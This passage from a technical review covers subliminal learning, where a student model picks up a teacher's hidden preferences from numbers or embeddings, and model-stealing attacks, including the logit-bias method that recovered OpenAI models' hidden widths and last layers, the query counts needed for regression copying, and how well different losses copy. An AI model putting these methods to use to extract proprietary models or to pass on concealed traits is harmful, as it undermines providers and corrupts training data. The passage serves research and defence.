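Li and colleagues explain the persistence by splitting each update into a part that always favours the teacher's task and two error terms. The errors can dominate any single step, but Li and colleagues assume, without proving it, that they average out over many steps.

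### How far the teacher can move

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested the small-move condition by raising the teacher's learning rate, which moves the teacher's weights further from the shared starting weights. Their networks had 512 units per hidden layer and three spare outputs.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
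|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

At the highest learning rate shown, the teacher still classified well, but its student had learned nothing useful. "Small" is a loose condition, though, since at a learning rate of 0.0001 the change in the teacher's first-layer weights was already 41% as large as the original weights.

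Chauhan and Shah attribute the collapse to a loss of similarity between the two networks' internal vectors. When they added increasing amounts of noise to the teacher's starting weights, student accuracy and a standard similarity score fell smoothly together. About half the effect remained at a score of 0.85. In the learning-rate test, however, the score was still 0.89 when accuracy had dropped to chance, so the loss of similarity cannot fully explain the collapse.

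Brockers and colleagues offer another reason. The student's ten outputs for the digits are never trained, so the final layer that computes them stays at its starting weights. If the teacher's final layer has moved far from those weights, the student's can no longer classify the digits from the hidden vectors, however well the student has copied them.

One experiment tested which layers must start with the same weights as the teacher's. Students received new random weights in one part of the network at a time, then trained on noise images with mean squared error. New weights in the final layer for the digit scores reduced accuracy to chance, and new weights in the final layer for the spare outputs reduced it sharply. But students with new weights in both hidden layers still learned to classify digits if there were enough spare outputs. Students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the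 teacher also succeeded, as did a convolutional network, a design commonly used for images.

The student and teacher therefore don't need to share all their starting weights, and sharing them all is not always enough. When Brockers and colleagues gave both networks very long hidden vectors, students failed even with identical starting weights, mainly because their final layer for the spare outputs drifted during training. Li and colleagues' control, which used different starting weights, failed because the final layers differed too. When only the final layers match, the student is doing ordinary regression. The spare outputs are weighted sums of the entries in the teacher's last hidden vector, and a student that computes the same weighted sums can match them by reproducing that vector. The shared digit layer then works on the student's hidden vector as it does on the teacher's.

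### Language models and the steering vector

The best-known version of the effect involves language models. A teacher instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, the researchers discard anything that is not a number, and a student trained on the remaining numbers comes to prefer owls. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

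These students train only on the numbers that the teacher happened to write. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* notes that transfer is less surprising when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training on probabilities can also transfer more of what the teacher learned. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher had learned to answer a certain kind of prompt with four integers, with an average error of 1.05. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text had an error of 3.73 on that task, while a student trained on the sampled text had an error of 5.88, worse than always guessing the mean. An embedding service returns real numbers, so its customers are closer to the position of the student trained on probabilities.

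In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues attribute most of the language-model effect to a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal vectors to shift its behaviour. They computed the teacher's vector as the average change that the instruction about the animal caused in its internal vectors. As the student trained on the numbers the teacher generated, its internal vectors shifted in nearly the same direction.

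Interventions suggested that the vector helps cause the transfer. When the researchers removed it from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the preference but not all of it, so the vector does not fully explain the transfer. The vector's effect on the original model also predicted which preferences would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to the original model did not change its stated favourite, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either.

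Blank and colleagues found the effect only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and only with low-rank training (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without passing on the preference. They attributed this failure to a small share of weights with very large gradients, which outweighed the weak signal along the steering vector. The failure is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the sign of the alignment but not its size.

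Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also saw the effect disappear when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same introductory prompt as training, but in 12.9% without it. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

Later work has overturned the general claim. Lawrence Feng reports in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* that low-rank training works at any rank, as does training all the weights, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained transfer by training all the weights of a small model with plain gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. Low-rank training and Adam seem to make the effect easier to produce, but neither seems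 to be required.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between independently initialised models. On the steering-vector account, this is because a vector that means "cat" in one model has side effects on number-writing that are specific to that model. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and another model, OLMo. Adding a model's own vector improved its predictions of its own number sequences, but adding OLMo's vector to OLMo worsened its predictions of Qwen's numbers. They tested only prediction and did not train a student on another model's numbers.

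Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, did report transfer across model families. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, summarise the condition as a semantically broad set of queries. The teacher's answers were ordinary text with explicit references to the trait filtered out. Such text can carry far more meaning than numbers, so a different model might pick up the trait from its meaning. If so, the two results are compatible.

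Tang and colleagues found transfer through numbers between different models, which makes the dispute harder to settle that way. They used two model families, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

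| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Only the first row meets the theorem's condition. In the second, the two models began their original training from the same random weights, but their weights had diverged before the experiment began. Transfer between different models therefore occurs but is usually weak, and for Pythia the strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

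Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model remained in Pythia, and 5% to 36% remained in OLMo.

When students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Among the small Pythia models, students that shared the teacher's starting weights had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, which directly reveal the preference. In a variant of the method that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names left almost no transfer from a Pythia model to a larger one.

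### What this means for a hidden encoder

A copier doesn't need to know a commercial encoder's starting weights, because regression fits the embedding directly. The digit experiments needed matching final layers because the student was tested through outputs it had never been trained on. A copier would normally train a new classifier on the student's embeddings, or compare the embeddings with one another, and neither use requires matching a hidden final layer.

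A small squared error on the queries doesn't guarantee that the student will match the teacher on inputs unlike them. A shared start could still help there, because a student pulled toward the teacher's weights might also behave more like the teacher on those inputs. This may be why researchers suspect that one commercial model was easier to copy because it shared a backbone with the copy, the public text encoder BERT. But the two-weight example shows that the pull can make individual answers worse, and nobody in these studies measured the pull's effect on a commercial encoder.

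The provider's training may also have moved the encoder too far from any public starting point. Outsiders who see only embeddings cannot measure the distance. A copier could start one student from each of several public models and compare their errors on held-out pairs. A lower error would be weak evidence of a shared origin, because that student's public model might already have been a better encoder.

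Even with the right starting weights, the copier would not recover the teacher's weights. A positive inner product only means that the student's step is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the teacher. In the two-weight example, the student's output matched the teacher's exactly on the one query, but its weights were still about 95% as far from the teacher's as they were at the start.

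## Output dimension: what more coordinates reveal

A classifier for ten kinds of image returns ten scores, while an encoder may return thousands of coordinates. Dziedzic and colleagues hypothesised that this makes encoders easier to steal, because each output reveals more about the model. *Can't Steal?* makes a similar argument. Both papers compare embeddings with classifier outputs, but the two differ in more than length. The encoders that Dziedzic and colleagues attacked returned either 512 or 2,048 coordinates, but they also differed in architecture and training data, so the results can't isolate the effect of vector length.

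### Counting equations

Suppose the teacher is a linear model, y = Wx, with n inputs and d outputs. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its n weights form one row of W. Each query gives one equation for every row, so the same n queries are enough to solve for all d rows, provided no query is a weighted sum of the others.

Three queries recover all three weights of a model with three inputs and one output, and three are also enough to recover all 6,000 weights if the model has 2,000 outputs. The longer vector supplies 2,000 times as many equations but has 2,000 times as many unknowns, so the copier needs the same number of queries. The same is true of regression, because the squared error is a sum of one term per coordinate and no two terms share a weight. Fitting one coordinate therefore gives no information about the weights for another.

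In a neural encoder, the last layer usually computes each coordinate as a weighted sum of the same hidden vector, so the weights in earlier layers can affect all the coordinates. Each extra coordinate then supplies another equation about the same unknown weights. If those earlier layers have one million unknown weights and each output has d coordinates, the copier needs at least 1,000,000/d queries to have as many equations as unknowns. That is 100,000 queries at 10 coordinates and 489 at 2,048.

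With fewer queries than this, different weights could generally give the same answers. These figures are only lower bounds, because having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. The last layer, for example, adds its own unknowns. If the hidden vector has 512 entries, each output coordinate has 512 weights that no other coordinate uses, which raises the minimum at 10 coordinates to 100,512 queries.

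At 2,048 coordinates, the width of the hidden vector limits what each answer reveals more than the number of coordinates does, because every output is a weighted sum of the same 512 numbers. Even a copier who already knew the last layer could learn only those 512 numbers from each answer, so the minimum is 1,954 queries, not the 489 it would be if all 2,048 coordinates were independent. Adding more coordinates would not reduce this minimum.

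The equations are also non-linear, so they may have many solutions, and gradient descent may not find any of them. But the count applies to recovering every weight. A student that only has to resemble the teacher on ordinary inputs may need far fewer queries, because many changes to the weights barely affect the outputs.

### Effective rank

The useful quantity in this argument is the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. A provider could return every coordinate twice, which would double the length of its vectors and tell customers nothing new. The rank of a set of vectors counts every direction with any variation at all, while the effective rank counts only those with appreciable variation. One common formula takes each direction's share pᵢ of the total variance and computes

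effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 4, while variances of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 give about 3.1. Some researchers compute effective rank from standard deviations instead, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

In exact arithmetic, an output direction with tiny variance still supplies an equation, but fitting it barely reduces the student's squared error, and rounding can erase it. Effective rank is therefore a better guide than exact rank to what a student will learn by regression.

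Long embeddings can be highly redundant. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) shortened vectors from several text encoders and measured how well they worked. Keeping only 512 of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 coordinates lowered its search score by about 1.5 points, and keeping only eight barely affected classification. Keeping random coordinates worked about as well as keeping the first ones, which suggests that the information is spread across the vector.

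Redundancy varies between encoders, though. At 128 coordinates, gte-Qwen2 lost about 0.8 points on clustering, while E5-large, which starts with 1,024 coordinates, lost about 13.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts. For three encoders with 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates, the estimates ranged from about 11 to 81, depending on the encoder and the instruction given with the text. Intrinsic dimension is the number of values needed to specify a position on the surface where the vectors lie, even if that surface is curved. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its points vary in two directions, so these encoders' effective ranks may be well above 81.

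Two studies of specialised texts also found that short vectors worked well. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), five encoders kept 94% to 98% of their search scores at 512 coordinates and at least 88% at 256. At 64 coordinates, one of them kept only 62.5%.

*Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data* (2026) used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance, to compress the vectors from OpenAI's smaller model. Cutting the vectors from 1,536 coordinates to 16 raised the English search score from 0.964 to 0.980. Several encoders scored close to the maximum of 1, so the test was probably too easy to show what the compression had lost.

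These experiments measure how useful the shortened vectors are. A direction that can be dropped without lowering search benchmark scores could still help a copier, because it depends on the same hidden layers as the other directions.

Embeddings with d coordinates can vary in at most d independent directions. Adding coordinates raises that limit but doesn't ensure that the encoder's outputs vary in more directions.

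The number of directions a copier sees also depends on the queries. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) plotted image embeddings from several datasets and found that each dataset occupied a small, separate part of the space. A copier who sends only one kind of input may therefore see little variation in many of the directions the encoder can use, no matter how many coordinates each embedding has.

### What a narrow student loses

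Someone copying a model may want the student to have fewer internal coordinates than the teacher's output, so that it takes less compute to run. A learned output layer can convert the student's shorter vector to the teacher's length, but it can't restore all the lost directions.

Suppose the teacher's vectors vary in four directions, with variances of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 7.5. The student computes two numbers for each input, and a linear output layer turns them into a four-coordinate vector. All the student's outputs then lie in a flat plane, however powerful the network that computes the two numbers. The student's squared error on an input is at least the squared distance from the teacher's vector to that plane. On average, this distance is smallest when the plane passes through the teacher's mean vector and contains the two directions with the most variance. The other two directions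 remain unexplained, so the squared error is at least

1 + 0.5 = 1.5

which is 20% of the total variance. More queries or longer training cannot reduce it further. A three-dimensional student could reduce the error to 0.5. In general, the minimum is the sum of the variances in the directions that the student has no room for.

The best two-dimensional student gives the same vector to two inputs that differ only in the lost directions. In principle, a non-linear output layer can avoid this limit by bending the plane into a curved surface that passes closer to the teacher's vectors.

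*BrainDistill* (2026) tested ways to handle the difference in length between student and teacher vectors in small models that decode intended movements from brain signals. Converting the student's vectors to the teacher's full length still lost information that the task needed. Compressing the teacher's vectors to directions chosen for the task produced better students, and it also worked better than compressing them with PCA or a random projection. A copier interested in a single task might therefore do better by discarding some of the teacher's coordinates.

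A student can have more coordinates than it effectively uses. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) trained a Turkish encoder with 768 internal coordinates to match a teacher that returned 3,072. Training raised the student's average search score from 0.236 to 0.593 and the effective rank of its vectors from 118 to 157, still far below 768. The training loss also included a small term that spreads vectors apart, so the copying alone may not explain the increase in rank. The low rank suggests that 768 coordinates did not tightly constrain this student, but it doesn't show which of the teacher's directions the student missed.

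### Recovering the last layer with singular values

If a model's output vector is longer than its last hidden vector, a copier can recover part of the model without training a student. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this with language models. The last layer of such a model multiplies a hidden vector g, with h entries, by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

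z = Wg

The vocabulary is much larger than h. The LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors with 4,096 to 8,192 entries.

A small example shows why this gap reveals the hidden width. Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden width of two, and its hidden vector g = (g₁, g₂) produces the logits g₁, g₂ and g₁ + g₂. Two prompts might produce the logit vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A third prompt with g = (2, 3) produces (2, 3, 5), which is twice the first vector plus three times the second. Every other logit vector is also a weighted sum of the first two, so they all lie in a two-dimensional plane inside a three-dimensional space.

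For a real model, the calculation has four steps.

1. Send more than h random prompts and record the full logit vector for each.
2. Stack the vectors as the columns of a matrix Q. This matrix equals WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors, so its rank is at most h.
3. Compute the singular values of Q, which measure how far the stacked vectors extend in each independent direction. Without rounding, at most h of them would be above zero. Rounding makes the rest small but not zero, so look for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. The number of values before that drop is the estimate of h.
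4. Take the directions that belong to the large singular values and scale each by its singular value. The result is WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

The matrix G changes the coordinates used to describe the hidden vector, which is called a change of basis. In the three-token example, doubling the first column of W and halving g₁ leaves every logit unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the outputs which version the model uses.

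Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from a transformer's logits. They can recover it up to a rotation or reflection, because a normalisation step places the hidden vectors on a sphere, which puts the logits on an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid takes a number of equations proportional to h², so they demonstrated this method only on a model with 14 million parameters.

The four-step method was tested on six open models. The error in W was measured after applying the change of basis that best aligned the recovered matrix with the true one.

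| Model | True hidden width | Recovered width | Error in W (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix has an error of about 0.02. The result for GPT-2 Small reflects the number of directions the model effectively uses, which is smaller than its full 768. The researchers examined the model's hidden vectors on 10,000 queries and found that they varied in only 757 directions at the model's usual numerical precision. At higher precision, all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest.

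Commercial services did not return full logit vectors. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias on four tokens pushed them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. Subtracting the known bias and the reference token's log-probability from each biased token's log-probability gave that token's logit relative to the reference. Repeating this with other tokens recovered the whole vector, at four logits per query. Finding only the width, h, takes fewer queries because logits for slightly more than h tokens are enough.

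With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked them not to publish two.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
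| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. They did not attempt it for the other three models, to keep those weights secure.

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after learning of the attack. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. A copier who can still set the bias can adjust it until a different token becomes the most likely, which reveals the difference between the two tokens' logits. The attack therefore remained possible, but the best version of this method needed about 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original.

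A provider could also disguise the width. The researchers added columns to GPT-2 Small's last layer and fed them random numbers, so that the width estimated from the singular values was 1,024. The added columns were small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged.

This attack uses linear algebra, with no student model, loss function or training. It produces a single matrix, which can't process new inputs without the layers below it, whereas regression produces a working model.

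The same calculation would work on an embedding service only if its embeddings had more coordinates than the hidden vector that feeds its last linear layer. Rescaling the embeddings to length one would not prevent it, since a rescaled vector stays in the same subspace. If the embeddings have no more coordinates than the hidden vector, they can vary in every direction, and the singular values reveal at most the output dimension, which every customer already knows. An encoder's owner could therefore block this calculation by truncating the embeddings to the hidden width or less.

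### Weights that the outputs cannot reveal

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method below the last layer, because the earlier layers are non-linear. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) argues that even perfect outputs may not contain the information needed to recover those layers, so a better algorithm would not be enough. Khilar, an independent researcher working alone, studied small artificial models.

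Some weights cannot be recovered from any number of queries or output coordinates because they never affect the output. For example, a single neuron might compute tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where tanh is a standard non-linear function. If x₂ is zero for every input that reaches the neuron, the output is the same whether w₂ is 5 or 5,000.

Khilar's model has the same problem on a larger scale. Its vectors have 64 entries, but the inputs to the layer under study vary in only eight directions. That layer has 32 neurons with 64 weights each, or 2,048 weights in total. For each neuron, the outputs depend on only eight combinations of its 64 weights, which leaves 56 free. The layer therefore has 32 × 56 = 1,792 unrecoverable values, or 87.5% of the total.

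Khilar confirmed this by making large changes to the weights in the unused directions. The logits changed by only about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The outputs did not determine the number of neurons either, because adding two neurons that cancelled each other widened the layer from 32 to 34 without changing any output.

Singular values can also be misleading for such a model. The inputs had only eight dimensions, but the hidden vectors spanned 40 because the non-linear layer had bent the surface on which they lay. The last-layer attack recovered a matrix for a 40-dimensional hidden space and did not reveal the simpler eight-dimensional structure. Analysing small neighbourhoods of the recovered vectors gave an intrinsic dimension of 7 to 8, close to the true figure.

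The toy model's inputs do not vary at all in the unused directions. A real model's inputs may vary slightly there, as GPT-2 Small's do in their weakest dozen directions. The weights that act on those directions would then slightly affect the outputs, and recovering them would require extremely precise outputs.

Carlini and colleagues cite earlier attacks that completely recovered small networks of a simple type, including some with several layers. Those attacks probed the network with tiny changes to numerical inputs, which isn't practical with a language model because its inputs are tokens.

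The unrecoverable weights have no effect on inputs like the queries, so a copy can work on those inputs even if its weights differ from the originals. These weights could matter if a later input produced hidden vectors in directions that the queries never reached.

### Experiments that vary the number of coordinates

Matryoshka embeddings would allow a clean test of whether longer vectors leak more about the teacher, because they are trained so that a shortened vector still works as an embedding (*SMEC*, 2025). An experimenter could train identical students on the first 64, 256 or 1,024 coordinates of the same teacher's outputs for the same queries, then compare how well each student predicts the first 64 coordinates on new inputs. If extra coordinates help a student learn the shared layers, the student trained on 1,024 should do best even on those 64. A small student might instead do worse,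 because it has to use some of its limited capacity to fit the other 960.

No published study seems to have run this test with a student that did not share the encoder's starting weights. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) trained a Persian search model on only the first 1,024 coordinates of its teacher's Matryoshka embeddings, but mainly to save on storage and data transfer, not to compare lengths.

Li and colleagues varied only the number of outputs, using students that shared the teacher's starting weights. In their digit experiment, the student learned from noise images to match between 1 and 100 spare outputs. Its accuracy on digits rose steeply at first and levelled off somewhere between 5 and 10 outputs. The best students reached about 83%, compared with 96% for the teacher.

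The researchers attribute the rise to a rank limit. Each spare output's error reaches the hidden layer through that output's own weights, so for a given input, the training signal from k outputs can move the hidden vector in at most k independent directions. The researchers attribute the plateau to the digit task, which seems to need only a few directions.

A similar pattern appeared with the language model that preferred cats. The student used MSE to match a random selection of the 3,584 coordinates in the teacher's last hidden vector, instead of training on numbers the teacher had written. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in about 6% of answers when it matched one coordinate, 50% to 63% with two to five, and about 88% with 500. The teacher's rate was 90.1%, and an untrained student's was about 3%.

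A few coordinates were therefore enough to transfer most of the preference, and the last 3,000 added almost nothing. But a single preference may depend on very few directions inside the model, while copying an encoder requires reproducing all the distinctions it makes between inputs. Neither experiment measured how many queries the extra coordinates saved.

The closest test with an ordinary encoder suggests that longer vectors can be worse for a small student. In *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them*, Takehi, Clavié and colleagues (2025) used squared error to train search models of 17 and 32 million parameters on a much larger teacher's embeddings. They settled on 1,024 coordinates. Longer teacher vectors lowered performance and 768 coordinates did slightly worse, but the paper gives no figures for either comparison.

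At 1,024 coordinates, distillation raised the larger student's search score from 0.576 to 0.626, but the smaller student's only from 0.556 to 0.567. Takehi and colleagues suspect that a simple squared-error loss works poorly when the teacher's and student's dimensions differ greatly. Their students used a two-layer, non-linear output section, so the limit for linear output layers does not apply directly. They measured search quality, which can fall even if the student has learned more about the teacher overall.

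*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that a much shorter embedding worked best on a different task. Its student reads a question and predicts how a language model's possible answers would be distributed in embedding space. The researchers used PCA to vary the number of coordinates. More coordinates made the teacher's own answers a better signal of uncertainty, but the student did best with 16.

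That student has to predict the average answer and how every pair of coordinates varies together. This takes 136 variances and covariances at 16 coordinates and 295,296 at 768, so adding coordinates makes its task harder much faster than under MSE. According to the paper, larger training sets should help the student keep up with the teacher. If the same is true of encoders, the best vector length for a copier will depend on both the query budget and the size of the student.

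## Experiments on image encoders: which loss copies best

A perfect copy has zero MSE, but a copier with a limited number of queries has to accept an imperfect one. The mathematics doesn't determine which loss then gives the most useful student. From 2022, several groups compared losses on image encoders. Contrastive losses usually gave higher downstream accuracy than MSE, but many of the experiments changed something else along with the loss.

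Most of the teachers were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and were trained on unlabelled images with methods such as SimCLR, a form of contrastive training. The experiments repeatedly use four image datasets for queries and downstream tasks. CIFAR10 and STL10 each contain photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, SVHN contains digits from house numbers, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes.

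### One teacher, four losses

Dziedzic and colleagues trained a SimCLR teacher with 512-coordinate outputs on CIFAR10. They sent it 9,000 images from CIFAR10's test set, trained a separate student with each loss, and scored the students by linear evaluation. Besides MSE and InfoNCE, they tried the soft nearest neighbour loss (SoftNN), which is also contrastive, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

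| Downstream task | Teacher | MSE | InfoNCE | SoftNN | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 79.0% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 63.9% |
| STL10 | 67.9% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 67.1% | 50.8% |
| SVHN | 65.1% | 58.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% | 49.5% |

MSE and InfoNCE were level on the two photograph tasks. On SVHN, InfoNCE was 10.8 points ahead, and its student beat the teacher by 4.5 points. An exact copy would have scored the same as the teacher, so this student gained accuracy by differing from it. The CIFAR10 scores may overstate every student's accuracy, because the queries included most of the CIFAR10 test images.

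A loss that also used the queries' class labels reached 78.5% on CIFAR10. Those labels came from the test set too, so the score is weak evidence of how well the loss copies.

The ranking changed when the teacher was trained on SVHN and the student learned from 9,000 SVHN queries. InfoNCE beat MSE on all three tasks (56.3% to 51.2% on CIFAR10, for example), and SoftNN did worse than MSE on all three. On SVHN, the teacher scored 80.5%, the MSE student 80.6%, and the InfoNCE student 86.2%.

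SimCLR trains its encoder with a small network on top, called a projection head, which is discarded after training. Dziedzic and colleagues tested whether a copier needs this head. A student trained on the outputs of the real head scored 75.6% on CIFAR10, slightly below the 76.9% of the SoftNN student trained directly on embeddings. Trying to recreate the head first lowered the score to 59.9%. A copier who sees only embeddings therefore loses little by not having the head.

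### The effect of the query budget

In another test, Dziedzic and colleagues copied the CIFAR10 teacher using 500 to 50,000 images from SVHN's training set. The table gives the students' accuracy on CIFAR10, where the teacher scored 79.0%.

| Queries | MSE | InfoNCE | SoftNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.1% | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| 1,000 | 43.4% | 38.6% | 40.0% |
| 5,000 | 55.6% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 60.4% |
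| 20,000 | 58.1% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| 50,000 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% |

MSE copied better than InfoNCE at small query budgets, but the two performed equally well at 10,000 queries, and MSE barely improved after that. The researchers concluded that MSE tends to work better for copiers who can make few queries, and InfoNCE for those who can make many.

The choice of queries mattered as much as the loss. Both losses produced students that scored 75.5% on CIFAR10 when the queries were 9,000 CIFAR10 images, and 59.3% when they were 10,000 house-number images.

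The student trained with MSE barely improved with more queries, even when tested on SVHN, the dataset the queries came from. Its accuracy was 58.1% after 1,000 queries and 59.3% after 50,000, compared with the teacher's 65.1%. A mismatch between queries and task therefore cannot fully explain why MSE stalled. More examples from the right distribution should have brought a well-trained student closer to the teacher, so the training procedure may have been flawed.

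The largest teacher in the study was a public ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. It returned 2,048 coordinates for each image. Its students trained on images from ImageNet's training set.

| Loss and queries | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.3% | 71.5% | 94.9% | 79.4% | 91.9% |
| MSE, 50,000 | 51.0% | 17.2% | 49.5% | 39.7% | 84.7% |
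| InfoNCE, 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 62.1% | 88.5% |
| MSE, 100,000 | 55.5% | 23.0% | 27.1% | 27.3% | 82.1% |
| InfoNCE, 100,000 | 68.1% | 38.9% | 63.1% | 61.5% | 89.0% |
| MSE, 200,000 | 56.1% | 22.6% | 47.8% | 55.4% | 87.6% |
| InfoNCE, 200,000 | 79.0% | 53.4% | 81.2% | 48.3% | 90.5% |

InfoNCE scored higher in 14 of these 15 pairings. But the MSE student's STL10 score fell from 49.5% to 27.1% when the number of queries doubled, then recovered to 47.8% when it doubled again. InfoNCE's SVHN score also dipped at 200,000 queries, before rising to 71.5% at 250,000. These swings suggest that training was unstable, so small differences in this table mean little.

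When the queries were 50,000 CIFAR10 images instead, MSE did better than InfoNCE only on the two datasets closest to the queries. It scored 75.7% to InfoNCE's 61.8% on CIFAR10, and 43.9% to 32.9% on CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It did worse on the other three tasks, including STL10, which shares most of its classes with CIFAR10 but has larger images. On STL10, the MSE student scored 27.3%, compared with 56.8% for InfoNCE.

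### Downstream accuracy and closeness to the teacher

Dziedzic and colleagues also measured the average distance between each student's vectors and the teacher's on the teacher's training images. For comparison, they used an encoder with the same architecture and training data as the teacher but a different random initialization.

| Teacher and queries | Unrelated encoder | MSE | InfoNCE | SoftNN |
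|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 teacher, 9,000 | 34.1 | 26.6 | 44 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR10 teacher, 50,000 | 34.1 | 14.6 | 40 | 12.8 |
| ImageNet teacher, 50,000 | 65.8 | 25.2 | 36.2 | 119.6 |

The MSE students were always closer to the teacher than the unrelated encoder was. With the CIFAR10 teacher, the InfoNCE students were farther away than the unrelated encoder, although they classified well. InfoNCE usually compares only the angles between vectors, so much of this distance may come from differences in vector length, which do not affect a search that ranks results by angle.

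InfoNCE was often the better choice in these experiments for building new classifiers. Someone who needs the teacher's coordinates, either to search a database of its vectors with a linear score or to reuse a classifier trained on them, has more reason to choose MSE. SoftNN gave the closest vectors for one teacher and by far the most distant ones for the other.

### Embeddings compared with class labels

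Dziedzic and colleagues compared embeddings with labels as a source for copying. They added a classification layer to the CIFAR10 teacher and trained it on the ten classes, then trained one student on the resulting labels and another on the embeddings. They then gave both students a new linear layer for each task.

| Information from the teacher | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
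| Class labels | 66.9% | 56.0% | 38.1% |

The embedding scores are the same as those of the InfoNCE student with 9,000 queries, so this comparison does not test regression with MSE. It also does not isolate the effect of output dimension. A label for one of ten classes carries at most about 3.3 bits and is the same for every image the classifier calls a cat, while the embedding is a list of real numbers that can distinguish one cat from another.

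The label is also specific to one task. A classifier for animals and vehicles has to give a house number one of its ten irrelevant labels, which probably explains why the gap was widest on SVHN. The comparison therefore varied the number of outputs, the kind of information in them and the loss the student could use.

*Can't Steal?* includes a closer comparison, between a teacher that returned embeddings and one that returned probabilities for all ten classes. Both outputs are real numbers, but the probabilities describe only one task. With STL10 images as queries, a student trained on the embeddings with MSE reached 50.0% on CIFAR10, while a student trained on the probabilities reached 35.9%.

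Embeddings helped most when the queries were unlike the task. The paper also measured how often the student's classifier agreed with the teacher's. With CIFAR10 queries, agreement was 78.5% for embeddings and 71.2% for labels. With SVHN queries, it was 50.7% for embeddings and 19.2% for labels.

### Training on altered images

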